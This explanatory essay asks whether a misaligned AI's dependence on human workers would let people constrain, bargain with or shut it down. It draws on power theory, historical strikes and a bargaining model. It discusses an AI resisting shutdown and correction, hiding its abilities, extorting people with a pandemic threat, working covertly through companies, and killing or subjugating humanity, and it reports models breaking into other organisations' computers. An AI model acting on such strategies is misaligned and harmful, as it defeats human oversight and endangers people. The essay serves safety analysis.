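AI Impacts assumed that the AI has long-term goals and needs to survive to achieve them. It admitted that AI might not have such goals, but said an AI without them would also have less reason to gather power and kill everyone.

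That reply doesn't apply to AIs whose long-term goals don't require them to survive. One commenter gave the example of a badly specified instruction to minimize future global warming caused by humans. An AI that followed it literally could count human extinction as complete success, even if its own chips failed a year later. AI Impacts acknowledged that murder-suicide happens among humans and remains a danger with AI, but found this less worrying than AIs that kill to gain power.

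The AI must also understand what it depends on. A reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* thought that any AI able to kill everyone in an instant would be too clever to overlook something so obvious. Another reader worried about a much weaker system, a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 chatbot experiment whose creator told it to destroy humanity. Such an AI might act out a villain's role without thinking ahead, seize enough computers and power to cause a disaster, and only later discover that nobody was left to make repairs. An AI could become able to do terrible damage well before it could run an industrial economy, so it might kill people it still needed.

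Such an AI might still fail to kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described a study he and two colleagues did of how an AI could cause human extinction. They concluded that it would need the goal of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, and human helpers who kept its actions hidden for long enough. It would also have to finish killing people without human support, because society would start to collapse before everyone was dead. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought a few thousand could revive the species. So an AI's dependence on humans might prevent extinction even if the AI ignored that dependence, but only after nearly everyone had died.

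### Constraint and leverage

A diver who breathes through a hose from a boat has a strong reason not to kill the crew running the air pump, even if they know nothing about her and have never thought of threatening her. She is under a constraint, meaning that one of her options would harm her whatever anyone else decides. The crew would have leverage only if they could credibly threaten to stop the pump unless she surfaced.

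The self-destruction argument describes a fairly narrow constraint of this kind. It gives the AI a reason to spare the people it needs for as long as it needs them. If Cotra's guess of tens of millions is right, those people make up about 1% of humanity or less. An optimist can answer that they depend on everyone else for food, medicine and much more. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that AI uses from the rest of the economy. A war or a pandemic would also be unlikely to spare exactly the workers the AI needs. A dependent AI would therefore probably find mass killing unattractive well before the killing threatened everyone, but nobody has worked out how many deaths the AI could withstand.

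The constraint also leaves the AI free to rule people without killing them. One reader who replied to AI Impacts expected a greedy AI's most efficient route to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some humans alive, possibly for generations. *Extinction Attacks* describes an AI that spends decades being helpful and trustworthy while people give it more and more authority. Killing them would then be optional. According to the essay, an AI planning an attack should wait until it has enough robots or "servile human workers" to make chips faster than they wear out.

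## Why does being needed not by itself give power?

Servile workers who kept an AI running might have no power over it, even if it couldn't do without them. Many past economies ran on slave labor, yet the slaves did not rule. The German sociologist Max Weber used this example in *Economy and Society* (1968), where he asked whether officials gain power as modern states come to need millions of them. He answered that being indispensable doesn't settle the matter for officials or for industrial workers, although some socialists thought that the economy's need for workers' labor gave them political strength. If being needed were decisive, Weber wrote, slaves should have held power wherever they did the work and free people thought it degrading.

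This argument relies on counterexamples, so it shows only that being needed is not enough to give power. Being needed may still help. In Haiti, the colony needed its slaves' labor just as much in 1790, before they began the organized armed revolt through which they defeated their masters between 1791 and 1804.

Weber also saw that an organization everyone needs can be easy to capture. An invading army can keep a country's officials at work by replacing only the people at the top, because the officials are used to obeying and everyone, including the invader, wants the services to continue. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised to see the ministers he had dominated for years carry on much as before. An AI that gained control of a power company's management might keep its repair crews working in the same way.

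Weber thought officials were powerful because they had expertise that the politicians in charge of their ministries lacked, rather than because they were needed. Officials protect this advantage by keeping what they know secret. Chip workers might likewise have some power over an AI that lacks their tacit knowledge, but an AI has a similar advantage over managers who rely on its advice and can't check it.

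### How dependence turns into power

Weber's example doesn't explain why the slaves' importance counted for so little. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, supplied a theory that can. He treated power as a feature of a relationship, since the same person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and Emerson set it equal to B's dependence on A:

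- Power of A over B = dependence of B on A
- Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

B depends more on A the more B wants what A supplies. B depends less on A when B can easily get the same thing elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so.

Emerson left the exact formula for dependence open, but a simple version divides how strongly one side wants something by the number of sources it has for it. Suppose an AI needs a transformer replaced, its desire for the replacement has a strength of 10, and only one crew can do the job. The AI's dependence on that crew is 10. If the crew's desire for paid work also has a strength of 10, but it has two possible customers, its dependence on the AI is 5. The crew then has what Emerson calls a power advantage of 10 − 5 = 5.

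If a second crew starts working in the area, the AI's dependence on the original crew falls to 5 and the crew's advantage disappears. With five crews, the AI's dependence on the original crew falls to 2, and the AI has an advantage of 3. The AI still needs the transformer replaced as badly as before, but other crews can now do it.

The same reasoning applies to Weber's example of slaves. A slave owner needed slaves but could usually buy a replacement for any one of them, while each slave depended on the owner for food and for relief from punishment. The owner could not have replaced them all at once, but Emerson counted a group as a single party only when its members act together, and he read Marx's appeal to the workers of the world as a call to do so. A thousand technicians who could each repair an AI's transformers don't have the power of a group if each negotiates alone.

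If two sides depend on each other equally, neither has a power advantage, but Emerson stressed that each still has power over the other. He compared two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, who committed a murder together in Chicago in 1924. Both relationships could be balanced, but Leopold and Loeb depended on each other far more, so each could have had profound control over the other. Similarly, people who relied on an AI as heavily as it relied on them could still threaten it, but it could threaten them just as effectively. Bargaining theory addresses how much each side could then demand.

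Emerson expected unequal relationships to change, especially when the stronger side used its power. If repair crews had the upper hand over an AI, his theory suggests four ways it could reduce their advantage:

- It could want less from them, for example by running fewer copies of itself.
- It could find alternatives, such as other contractors or robots.
- It could make the crews value the relationship more. Emerson noted that prestige works well for this, because people prize it and it costs little to give.
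- It could leave the crews with fewer alternatives, perhaps by agreeing with other employers not to hire them.

A threat to stop work can weaken later threats, because it gives the AI a reason to prepare for them. Power can also shift without anyone planning it. Emerson imagined two children who are each other's only playmate until one makes another friend. That child then needs the first playmate less and slowly comes to dominate their games, even if neither child understands why.

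Emerson defines power as a potential that becomes visible only when someone makes a demand and the other side resists. A crew that unknowingly repairs an AI's power supply could therefore have power in his sense, but it would have no leverage in the sense used here because it couldn't make a credible threat.

### A raise or a shutdown

Workers in the same job can have much more power where they have a union. Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguished workers' structural power from their associational power. Structural power comes from workers' place in the economy, as when labor is scarce or a group holds a strategic position in a key industry. Associational power comes from the organizations workers form, such as unions, political parties and works councils.

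A tanker driver would have a lot of structural power over an AI whose data center had lost grid power and was down to its last day of diesel. The driver could probably charge three times the usual price, but the AI would get its diesel and keep running. To make the AI abandon a project, the driver would have to refuse the money and expect other drivers to refuse it too. An organization could help by supporting drivers who lost income and by making demands on behalf of all of them. Structural power alone is therefore more useful for getting higher pay from an AI than for controlling it.

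Wright noted that structural power can influence associational power. The few dozen technicians in a data center see one another at work and might organize easily. The staff of ASML's more than 5,000 suppliers would be much harder to organize, because many of them have probably never heard of one another.

A strong union might also decide to help the AI. Wright's main claim was that employers lose at first as workers grow stronger, but can gain from further increases once workers' power passes some threshold. One of his reasons was that workers with secure jobs are more willing to accept new technology. Suppose a technicians' union agreed to train repair robots in return for guaranteed wages. This could be a good deal for its members, but the AI would no longer depend on them, so they could no longer stop its repairs.

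### What happens when people stop cooperating

Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent resistance, had much more confidence in refusal than Weber did. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp 1990), he argued that rulers have no power of their own. They need people to accept their authority, work for them, lend them skills, share or go along with their beliefs, supply resources and punish those who disobey. All of this depends on cooperation, which people can withdraw. In *Social Power and Political Freedom* (Sharp 1980), he wrote that a ruler's power shrinks roughly in proportion to how much people restrict these sources. He thought a regime was close to its end if people kept refusing despite punishment.

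Sharp's strongest point is that a dictator also needs cooperation to punish people or force them to work. Mass arrests require police, who may make only a halfhearted effort, and soldiers may mutiny.

Sharp did not think dependence alone would bring a ruler down. Refusal has to be widespread and continue even when the ruler punishes it. He also thought people need independent organizations to act through, such as religious groups, towns and political parties, because a united ruling minority can otherwise deal with them "one by one". He and Wright largely agree on this point, and his view is closer to Weber's than it first appears.

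In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Brian Martin (1989) objected that Sharp's theory makes consent look too much like a free choice by individuals, though Martin thought it was more useful to activists than rival theories that explained society better. Factory workers could in principle leave and start production somewhere else, he wrote, but if the new site belonged to someone else, police would evict them, and their old employer would usually have little trouble finding replacements. Differences in pay, skill, sex and ethnicity can divide workers, and many workers benefit from the system that exploits them. Unions don't always solve this problem, since some restrain their own members, for instance by opposing strikes that the leadership hasn't approved.

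Martin also pointed out that people can bring down a ruler without gaining control over what follows. Iranians overthrew the Shah in 1978–79 largely by nonviolent means, and a system of centralized repression soon took his place. Similarly, if people deprived one misaligned AI of power, another AI, or the company that built the first one, might be in a good position to replace it.

Another critic, Koen Koch, had argued that modern states hold so much power in their own institutions that losing popular support would hardly weaken them. Martin replied that Koch had misunderstood the theory, because Sharp included soldiers, police and officials among the people who can refuse. This reply works for governments, whose institutions are made up largely of people, but it would not work for an AI that had replaced its guards and administrators with machines. Such an AI might still need as many miners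 and electricians as a dictator does, but it could punish them without anyone's cooperation. The order in which AI takes over jobs therefore matters, because an AI that automates policing before repairs could become much harder to resist while still depending on people.

### Three strikes

Whether strikers win can depend heavily on conditions other than how much their work is needed. In each of the three cases below, society badly needed the strikers' work, but only the strikers in Northern Ireland won. Each strike had several causes, and three cases can't establish a general rule.

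On May 15, 1974, workers in Northern Ireland began a strike called by the Ulster Workers' Council (UWC) against a new government in which Protestant unionists shared power with Catholic nationalists. The strikers were loyalists, mostly working-class Protestants determined to keep Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom. Power workers were central to the strike. Four-hourly power cuts began at seven that morning, and several factories had closed by lunchtime, according to The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike*. By May 19, the power workers were supplying only about half of the electricity Northern Ireland needed, according to a press report from that day (Papers Past, *Northern Ireland facing chaos*).

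The government had almost nobody to replace them. CAIN's *Chronology of some relevant events prior to the UWC strike* records that ministers learned on May 18 that the Army could not run the power stations on its own. Three days later, Hume (1974), the minister responsible for commerce, told the Northern Ireland Assembly that only two stations were operating, both at greatly reduced output. The press report had counted one of five still running, so the exact number is uncertain, but the government was in a very weak position either way.

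The workforce was divided. Phoenix's *Debate raged on how to handle strikers* reports that about 40% of the staff at Coolkeeragh power station, most of them Catholic, were still coming to work. Hume had heard that if they were allowed to continue, Ballylumford, a station in a loyalist area, would close completely. The strikers at Ballylumford could therefore cancel out the work done at Coolkeeragh. Loyalist paramilitary groups also supported the strike and intimidated people who wanted to work, so the shutdown was not simply a mass withdrawal of consent.

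The power-sharing government collapsed on May 28, when its leader, Brian Faulkner, resigned. Melaugh, in *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, calls the fourteen-day strike a landmark. It shows how quickly a small group can win when it controls something that everyone needs at once and nobody else can supply. But the strikers did not gain control of the government. Britain resumed ruling Northern Ireland directly from London.

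Three years later, loyalist leaders tried to repeat the success, but the electricity workers refused to join and the strike caused only limited disruption to power. Northern Ireland presumably needed electricity as much in 1977 as in 1974, so the important difference was the power workers' willingness to stop work.

British coal miners also succeeded at first and later failed. Early in 1974, a miners' dispute put much of British industry on a three-day week, and Edward Heath's government lost an election it had called during the crisis. In March 1984, the miners struck again, this time against plans to close pits. Coal still produced most of Britain's electricity, but Margaret Thatcher's government had built up large stocks at power stations, and the electricity industry burned much more oil than usual. The winter passed without the power cuts the strikers had hoped for, and in March 1985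 they went back to work without an agreement.

The miners were also divided. Their union never held a national ballot on the strike, and most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. Coal from the working pits helped make the stockpiles last, so it is hard to say whether the stockpiles or the division hurt the strike more. Because of both, the outcome came to depend on whether the power stations would run out of coal before the miners ran out of money.

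An AI could prepare for a strike in much the same way, by stockpiling. This would work best for chips and spare parts, which it could store for years. It would work much less well for diesel, since even a well-supplied data center has only about four days' worth. A strike at a chip factory would therefore be more like the miners' strike, while a strike by tanker drivers during a blackout would be more like the 1974 strike in Northern Ireland.

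American air traffic controllers lost a strike in 1981 because their employer could replace them. Nearly 13,000 walked out, according to Labor History Resource Project's *Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO)*. Zinn Education Project's *Aug. 3, 1981* reports that the strike began on August 3 and that President Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return, then fired the 11,345 who did not.

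The government replaced the strikers with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers (UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike*). These 5,900 people were fewer than half as many as had walked out, but they kept roughly half or more of the flights going. ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* says that traffic was back to 75% of normal within two days, thanks partly to contingency plans made long before. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2012) says that flights fell by about half and gives automation some of the credit for keeping the rest going.

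The strikers' skills were still valuable after they were replaced. The government had to train new controllers, and staffing took years to recover. But the government could put up with degraded service for longer than the strikers could go without their jobs. In October, the Federal Labor Relations Authority stripped the union of its right to represent controllers. An AI might also choose to put up with degraded service if a partial workforce could keep its most important data centers running.

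### Where the comparison with an AI is weak

In some ways, an AI would be in a worse position than these governments. Reagan had military controllers, and Thatcher had years to stockpile coal. An AI that turned against people today would have very few robots able to do skilled repairs, so it would have to persuade, deceive or coerce other people into replacing any workers who refused to do them. The state might also side with the strikers. In Martin's account, the police evict workers who take over someone else's property, but a government that wanted an AI shut down could order the police to protect the workers who stopped its repairs.

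A strike against an AI could be harder to win if its aim were to shut the AI down. The air traffic controllers wanted better conditions, higher pay and a 32-hour week, and their employer could have granted all of this and continued to exist. A misaligned AI that wants to stay in existence would resist being shut down much more strongly than it would resist paying workers more. In Emerson's terms, people might have enough power to overcome its resistance to a raise but not to a shutdown. They would have a better chance if they demanded something smaller, such as limits on which systems it could access, though such limits might not make it safe.

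The biggest difference is that the strikers in all three cases knew whom they were opposing. The controllers heard Reagan's ultimatum, the miners knew which government and managers wanted to close their pits, and the power workers in Northern Ireland knew which government they wanted to bring down. Martin thought that Sharp's theory works best when there is "an obvious oppressor". A misaligned AI could avoid looking like one by working through ordinary companies, whose managers might not know what it was doing. A line crew as skilled and organized as the power workers in 1974 could still repair the AI's electricity supply because the job looked like any other.

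## How much could humans demand from an AI that depends on them?

Suppose the line crews do know that they are serving a misaligned AI, and that everyone whose work it needs can bargain with it as a single party. Both assumptions are generous to the optimists, but they let us ask how much people could get by threatening to stop work.

In the preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a simple bargaining model to work out when people would end up at least as well off as they were before AI, even if the AI didn't care about them at all. Mutualism is the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners. Leaving people no worse off is a much lower bar than giving them control, because an AI that wouldn't give up a tenth of its resources to keep its workers would hardly let them shut it down.

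### The most an AI would pay

The model needs six quantities:

- The human share, x, is the fraction of all resources that people get. The AI gets the rest.
- The AI's independence, θ (theta), is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without people. At θ = 0 it produces nothing without them, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them at all.
- The sustaining share, x̄, is the smallest share that keeps human labor, and the institutions and infrastructure behind it, going.
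- The break-even share, x_h, leaves people exactly as well off as they were before AI.
- The cost that people can impose, γ (gamma), is the output the AI would lose to human resistance if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could ever produce.
- The AI's bargaining power, p, runs from 0 to 1 and covers advantages such as patience and speed.

An AI that gives people a share x of the resources keeps 1 − x, and it produces 1 − x of its maximum output as long as people keep working. If it does without people, it keeps all the resources but produces only θ of its maximum output. It therefore gains from a deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so x must be less than 1 − θ. For example, an AI that could produce 60% of its maximum output without people would give them less than 40% of the resources. Any deal would also give people at least x̄, because they could not keep working on less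 and the AI would get nothing in return.

The AI's overall capability doesn't affect this limit. An AI that is a thousand times as capable gains a thousand times as much from human help, but it could also produce a thousand times as much alone. People could therefore demand a lot from an AI far more capable than they are, as long as it still needed them.

How much people need depends on what they can do with the resources they get. Mohseni writes their well-being as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of the resources and s is how productive resources are in human hands. Each extra bit of resources adds less than the one before. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, so their well-being was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI technology raises s to 10, people reach 0.63 again when 10x = 1, so x_h = 0.1. A tenth of the resources then makes them as well off as all the resources did before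 AI.

Now suppose keeping people working takes 5% of the resources, so x̄ = 0.05. A deal that leaves both sides better off must give people more than 10% but less than 1 − θ. Such a deal exists only while θ is below 0.9.

People might go on working for the AI after that point. At θ = 0.92, the AI would still pay up to 8%, which is enough to keep them working, but their well-being would be at most about 0.55. They might accept this if refusing would leave them even worse off.

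### How much of that people would get

How close people get to 1 − θ depends on their disagreement point, which is what they would be left with if bargaining failed. This can be worse than life before AI, because the AI might fight them or outbid them for land and energy. Suppose a breakdown would cost people half their former well-being, leaving them with 0.32.

Mohseni predicts the outcome with a standard formula based on work by the mathematician John Nash. Each side's gain is how much better off it is with a deal than at its disagreement point. The two sides settle on the division that makes the product of their gains as large as possible, with each gain weighted by that side's bargaining power. If the AI depends fully on people and the two sides have equal bargaining power, people in the worked example get about 25% of the resources. Their well-being rises to 0.92, much higher than before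 AI.

An AI with nearly all the bargaining power could in effect make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It would offer just enough to keep people working or to match their disagreement point, whichever was more. In the example, the 5% that keeps them working gives them a well-being of 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 0.39. They would accept, because their well-being at the disagreement point is only 0.32. They would then be much worse off than before AI, even though the AI would produce nothing if they refused.

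That combination may be rare in practice. Mohseni treats bargaining power as separate from dependence, but an AI that would run out of diesel in four days couldn't wait long in a negotiation. It would have much more bargaining power over chipmakers, whose absence might not hurt it for years.

As the AI grows more independent, it needs less bargaining power to leave people worse off. Mohseni's formula gives these thresholds for the worked example:

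| AI's independence (θ) | Most it would give people | Bargaining power above which people are worse off than before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.54 |
| 0.9 or more | 10% or less | Any |

If an AI could do 80% of its work alone and had slightly more bargaining power than people, people probably wouldn't get a deal that was good for them, though one that benefited both sides would still be possible in principle. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62% of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37%. In the other cases where such a deal existed, the AI's bargaining power left people with too little. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

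People could also threaten to do damage. If the damage would reduce the AI's output by a fraction γ of its maximum, the most the AI would give them rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. For example, if θ = 0.95 and γ = 0.2, the AI would give people up to 25% of the resources to avoid a conflict, compared with 5% if they couldn't do any damage.

But γ is a fraction of what the AI can produce, so if the AI became ten times as capable and people could do only the same amount of damage, γ would fall to 0.02. The AI would then give up at most 7%, less than the 10% people need. Mohseni doesn't call a deal mutualism if it rests only on such threats, since the AI would be better off if people didn't exist. The threats would still give people leverage, and would be their only leverage once the AI no longer needed human work.

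### When someone else can do the job

All of this assumes that people bargain together. Suppose instead that two identical groups can each supply everything the AI needs, and that each makes its own demand. If one group demands enough to restore its well-being to 0.63, the other can win the work by demanding only enough to reach 0.60. The first can then lower its demand to 0.55. Each group would rather do the work for any well-being above 0.32 than lose it, so they undercut each other until both are left with 0.32, their disagreement point.

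In the simple version of Emerson's theory, a second crew halved the AI's dependence on the first. Mohseni proves that a second crew wipes out everything the first could have gained by bargaining, however badly the AI needs the work. To do better, people must control a chokepoint with no rival supplier, or create one by forming a coalition that nobody undercuts.

The proof works only if one group of workers is enough. If the AI needed both groups at once, neither could replace the other, and each could hold out for more. So how much workers could demand depends heavily on how many spare workers there are. If the AI needs tens of millions of people, as Cotra guesses, it might need nearly everyone with certain skills, and those workers would be hard to undercut. A data center that needs a few dozen technicians could probably find replacements.

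Whoever controls ASML has the leverage that comes from its EUV machines, an obvious chokepoint, and might use it only for themselves. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays better off than before AI until θ is above 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. The other 95% do much worse, and even when θ is only 0.5, they need the AI to care about them a great deal to stay better off than before.

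But the example assumes that most people have less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more in a conflict. If they had the elite's bargaining power and its smaller losses, they too would stay above their old level at θ = 0.5. So the example doesn't show that control of chips would give a few people a much stronger position, only what could happen if it did.

If several AIs wanted the same human workers, they would bid against one another until people got the full 1 − θ. None would bid more, because it would then do better without people. But copies of one AI, or AIs run by the same company, might agree not to bid against each other.

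### Why a good deal might not last

An AI that depends on people today has a strong incentive to promise them good terms forever. In the worked example, people with equal bargaining power get 25% of the resources when θ is 0. Suppose the AI promises to keep giving them this share if they let it build robots. Once the robots can do 90% of the work, losing human labor would reduce the AI's output by only 10%, so the AI would be better off losing that labor than giving people 25% to keep it. If the two sides bargained again with equal power, people would get less than 7% and be worse off than before AI.

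If people foresee this, they have good reason to stop the robots from being built. Both sides could lose as a result, because the robots might produce enough to make everyone richer. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A party gaining power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the party losing power may act while it still can.

Mohseni considers a case where people can halt the AI's progress after a first agreement. The second agreement depends on how independent the AI has become by then and how much bargaining power it has. If the AI doesn't care about people, people halt its progress in 65% of the combinations tested, even though continuing could have left both sides better off.

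Surprisingly, this rises to 86% if the AI cares about people a fair amount. Such an AI treats people so well under the first agreement that they have more to lose by letting it become independent. These wasteful halts disappear only when the AI cares about people and hardly at all about its own goals.

A promise that the AI could not break would solve the problem. But whatever enforced the promise would have to hold even against an AI that might later become smart enough to get around it. People would also have to negotiate the terms, and they would get better ones before the AI became independent. They would need to judge when that was about to happen, which could be difficult because a capable AI that expected to be halted would have a reason to hide its abilities. They would also need to be able to halt the AI. The model assumes they could, but the companies that stood to profit from the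 robots might not agree to stop.

### The case for trade

Some optimists think that people will have something to offer even when AI is better than they are at everything. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) bases this argument on comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others would by spending time on it. Smith's example is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still hires the secretary, because typing would take time away from deals.

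The full essay, which Smith reposted in 2026, applies this to AI. Suppose some amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces only $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, it makes sense to use it for engineering and leave the medical work to the human. Smith argues that cheaper computing wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for computing power.

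In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage means θ is less than 1, but people need 1 − θ to be greater than x_h. Suppose Smith's doctor and engineer are the whole economy. Together they produce $2,200, of which the AI could produce $2,000 alone, so it would give up at most about 9% of the total to keep the human, slightly less than the 10% people need in the worked example. If the AI's work became ten times as valuable and the doctor's stayed the same, that share would fall to about 1%.

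Smith's argument assumes that humans own the AI, which would make them very rich. He could reply that the doctor's work would then become more valuable too, since patients would happily pay $2,000 for an appointment. But a misaligned AI that kept what it produced might have no use for doctors. One of the worries Smith listed is that AI will come to own its means of production.

Smith also stressed that good jobs for everyone are possible but not guaranteed. Comparative advantage protects people only if something limits the supply of AI without also limiting people. Limited computing power does this, but limited energy doesn't, because people need energy too. If more energy were all it took to make more AI, it could be profitable to use the energy for AI and let people starve. Smith thought governments would probably prevent this, and he noted that chip factories are also a bottleneck. In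 2026, he recommended laws to stop data centers from taking too much land and energy. Such laws would protect people only if they could still restrict AI when human labor was worth very little.

Matthew Barnett's argument in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) relies less on human labor. He argued that misaligned AIs should be able to own property and make contracts, so that they could pursue their goals openly. His example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If it is about as capable as a person, it will get more paperclips by buying and making them legally than by committing crimes that could get it deactivated.

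Barnett accepted that AIs could harm people more easily as human labor mattered less. But he thought they would also have less reason to, because people would rarely get in their way. He compared people in that position to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never interfere with anyone else's plans.

He recognized that people might instead end up like wild animals, which humans often kill just by clearing land. He gave three reasons to doubt this:

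- People can negotiate and make agreements, which wild animals cannot.
- AIs might adopt norms that protect weaker agents, since each of them could one day be weaker than newer AIs.
- People might enhance themselves enough to keep up.

The point about norms is the most useful here because it would still apply if human labor were worthless. Being able to negotiate doesn't help humans much if the AI wants nothing from them.

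Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get all it wanted without taking anything of theirs. In the worked example, people's disagreement point would then be 0.63 instead of 0.32, and even an AI with all the bargaining power could not push them below it. But an AI with open-ended goals would want people's land and energy, and it could take both just by paying more.

A critic who replied to Barnett was more worried about extortion. An AI could demand a large payment for not releasing a pandemic, and people would be better off paying. The AI could then repeat the threat and demand much more. Barnett answered that even this would not leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because trade with AIs would create so much new wealth. He expected people to get at least a comfortable retirement, but admitted that he had not fully defended this. Growth in wealth alone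 doesn't guarantee such a retirement. In the take-it-or-leave-it case, the deal makes both sides richer than a breakdown would, and people still end up with 0.39.

Humans could also retire comfortably without having control over the AI. In another version of the model, people value being able to correct the AI, and no amount of extra consumption makes up for losing that ability completely. An AI with modest goals might need few resources to give them everything else they wanted, but it would still have a reason to resist correction, since correction could stop it from achieving its goals. The more reliably people could correct it, the more it would have to care about them to accept being corrected.

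The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have the most detailed plan for keeping trade going. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that current law pushes people and AIs toward conflict. A company can switch off or reprogram a misaligned AI at any time, so the AI has little to lose by attacking first, and people have reason to attack before it does.

They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. In their example, a buyer who takes delivery and doesn't pay gets a payoff of 5 if no court enforces the deal, while an honest exchange gives each side 3. Both sides therefore cheat, and each ends up with 1. If a court makes cheaters pay, cheating brings only 2, and both sides do better by keeping their word. An AI could then develop a vaccine in return for computing time, and each side would come to expect more from future deals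 than from war.

Salib and Goldstein accept that humans and AIs couldn't simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on many small contracts that ordinary courts can enforce.

Mohseni mainly objects that trade keeps the peace only while future trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules. As θ approaches 1, the AI gains almost nothing from trading with people. Salib and Goldstein partly agree, since they exclude AIs strong enough to reliably overpower humanity, which "may simply not need anything from humans". They expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for a long time, even to AIs that seem extraordinarily powerful. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long people will stay useful.

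Salib and Goldstein disagree with Mohseni more sharply about commitment. They recognize that people may want to crush an AI that is becoming more powerful, but they think trade avoids the problem because it creates new value for both sides. In Mohseni's example, people sometimes halt the AI even though there is new value to share, because they expect to get too little of it. Mohseni's argument seems stronger if the AI is quickly becoming independent. The AI could also spend its earnings on the robots that would make it independent.

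Rights might still help by giving AIs property that a court could take away. In the model, this would raise γ, which is what the AI loses in a conflict. But somebody has to enforce the penalty against an AI that people can no longer overpower. If other AIs enforce it, people need those AIs to care about humans. The proposal would also stop owners from confiscating what an AI earns, so people would give up some of the control they have now.

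### How far to trust the model

Mohseni's preprint has not been peer reviewed, but anyone can check the 1 − θ limit with a few lines of algebra. The larger claim, that people will lose their leverage, depends on θ rising and γ falling as AI becomes more capable, which Mohseni assumes and the model does not show. If Lee is right that robots will need people for another 50 years, θ could stay low for most of that time and people could strike good bargains.

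The model also leaves out how long each kind of refusal takes to cause harm, since an AI in it has either all the human help it needs or none. The results depend partly on the bargaining formula. In a smaller test, both sides came out ahead without any care from the AI in 36% of cases under Nash's formula, and in 59% under a rule that gives each side an equal gain. Mohseni attributes the difference to the units in which the model measures each side's gains.

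*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model with no bargaining. In the model, AI systems that share the same software and data centers can all fail at once, and people choose which ones to restore. If people favor the systems that have helped them, helpful AI can outlast its rivals. Helpful AI loses this advantage if people can't tell which systems were helpful, or if AI can restore itself. The advantage can also disappear because judging AI systems takes effort and everyone shares the benefits, so each person is tempted to leave the judging to others.

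One of their results supports the optimists. If AI can't restore itself at all, a shrinking human population weakens the AI too, and under their assumptions the AI cannot drive people to extinction. As in the self-destruction argument, this protects people but doesn't give them control over the AI.

In most of Mohseni's results, humanity is a single party that can accept or refuse an offer. Real crews, companies and governments would have to agree on what to demand, and some of them might take a separate deal. Even the rival groups that undercut each other in the model know that their customer is an AI, which gives them an advantage over a real line crew.

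## Must the people who keep an AI running know what they are serving?

To refuse to serve an AI because it is misaligned, workers have to know both that their work sustains it and that it is misaligned. They may know only one of these things. A technician who replaces servers for a famous AI company knows that his work sustains its AI, but he may have no reason to think the AI is misaligned. An electrician who reads the news may be sure that some AI is misaligned without knowing that she helps to power it.

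### What an electrician can see

Suppose an electrician replaces a circuit breaker at a substation. Her work order gives the breaker's number, the fault, the safety steps and the hours when the line will be dead. It doesn't list who uses the electricity, because she can do the job without knowing. A contractor pays her with money from a utility, which gets it from thousands of customers, so she would earn the same whether the line fed a hospital or an AI's data center.

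Some substations serve a single large data center. The people who work there know this, but they can't tell what the data center's chips are doing. Its operator might use the chips to answer customers' questions in the morning, train a new model at night and rent some of the machines to a bank. If a misaligned AI were buying computing time through an ordinary company, the manager who ordered the extra power might not know what the chips were doing either.

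Workers closer to the AI can know more about what they are serving. A tanker driver who delivers diesel to a data center knows where the fuel is going, while a quartz miner can't know which chips the quartz will end up in. This helps the optimists' case, because the people nearest the data center are also the ones whose refusal would disrupt a running AI soonest. Workers who didn't know which data center the AI was using could refuse to serve any of them, but that would also cut off every hospital and bank that relied on those data centers.

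The people who keep an AI running can't tell from that work what the AI wants. A misaligned AI can use the same amount of power as an aligned one and pay its bills on time. Someone has to study what it does and how it reasons, and the people best placed to do that usually work for the operator. An electrician would have to learn what they found from them directly, or through a government or the press. To act together, she and her colleagues would each also need to know that the others had heard.

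### How long it took the operators to find out

In 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both discovered that AI models they were training or testing had broken into other organizations' computers. None of these incidents was a takeover attempt. Both companies could have stopped their models at any time, but they were slow to do so because they didn't know about the break-ins.

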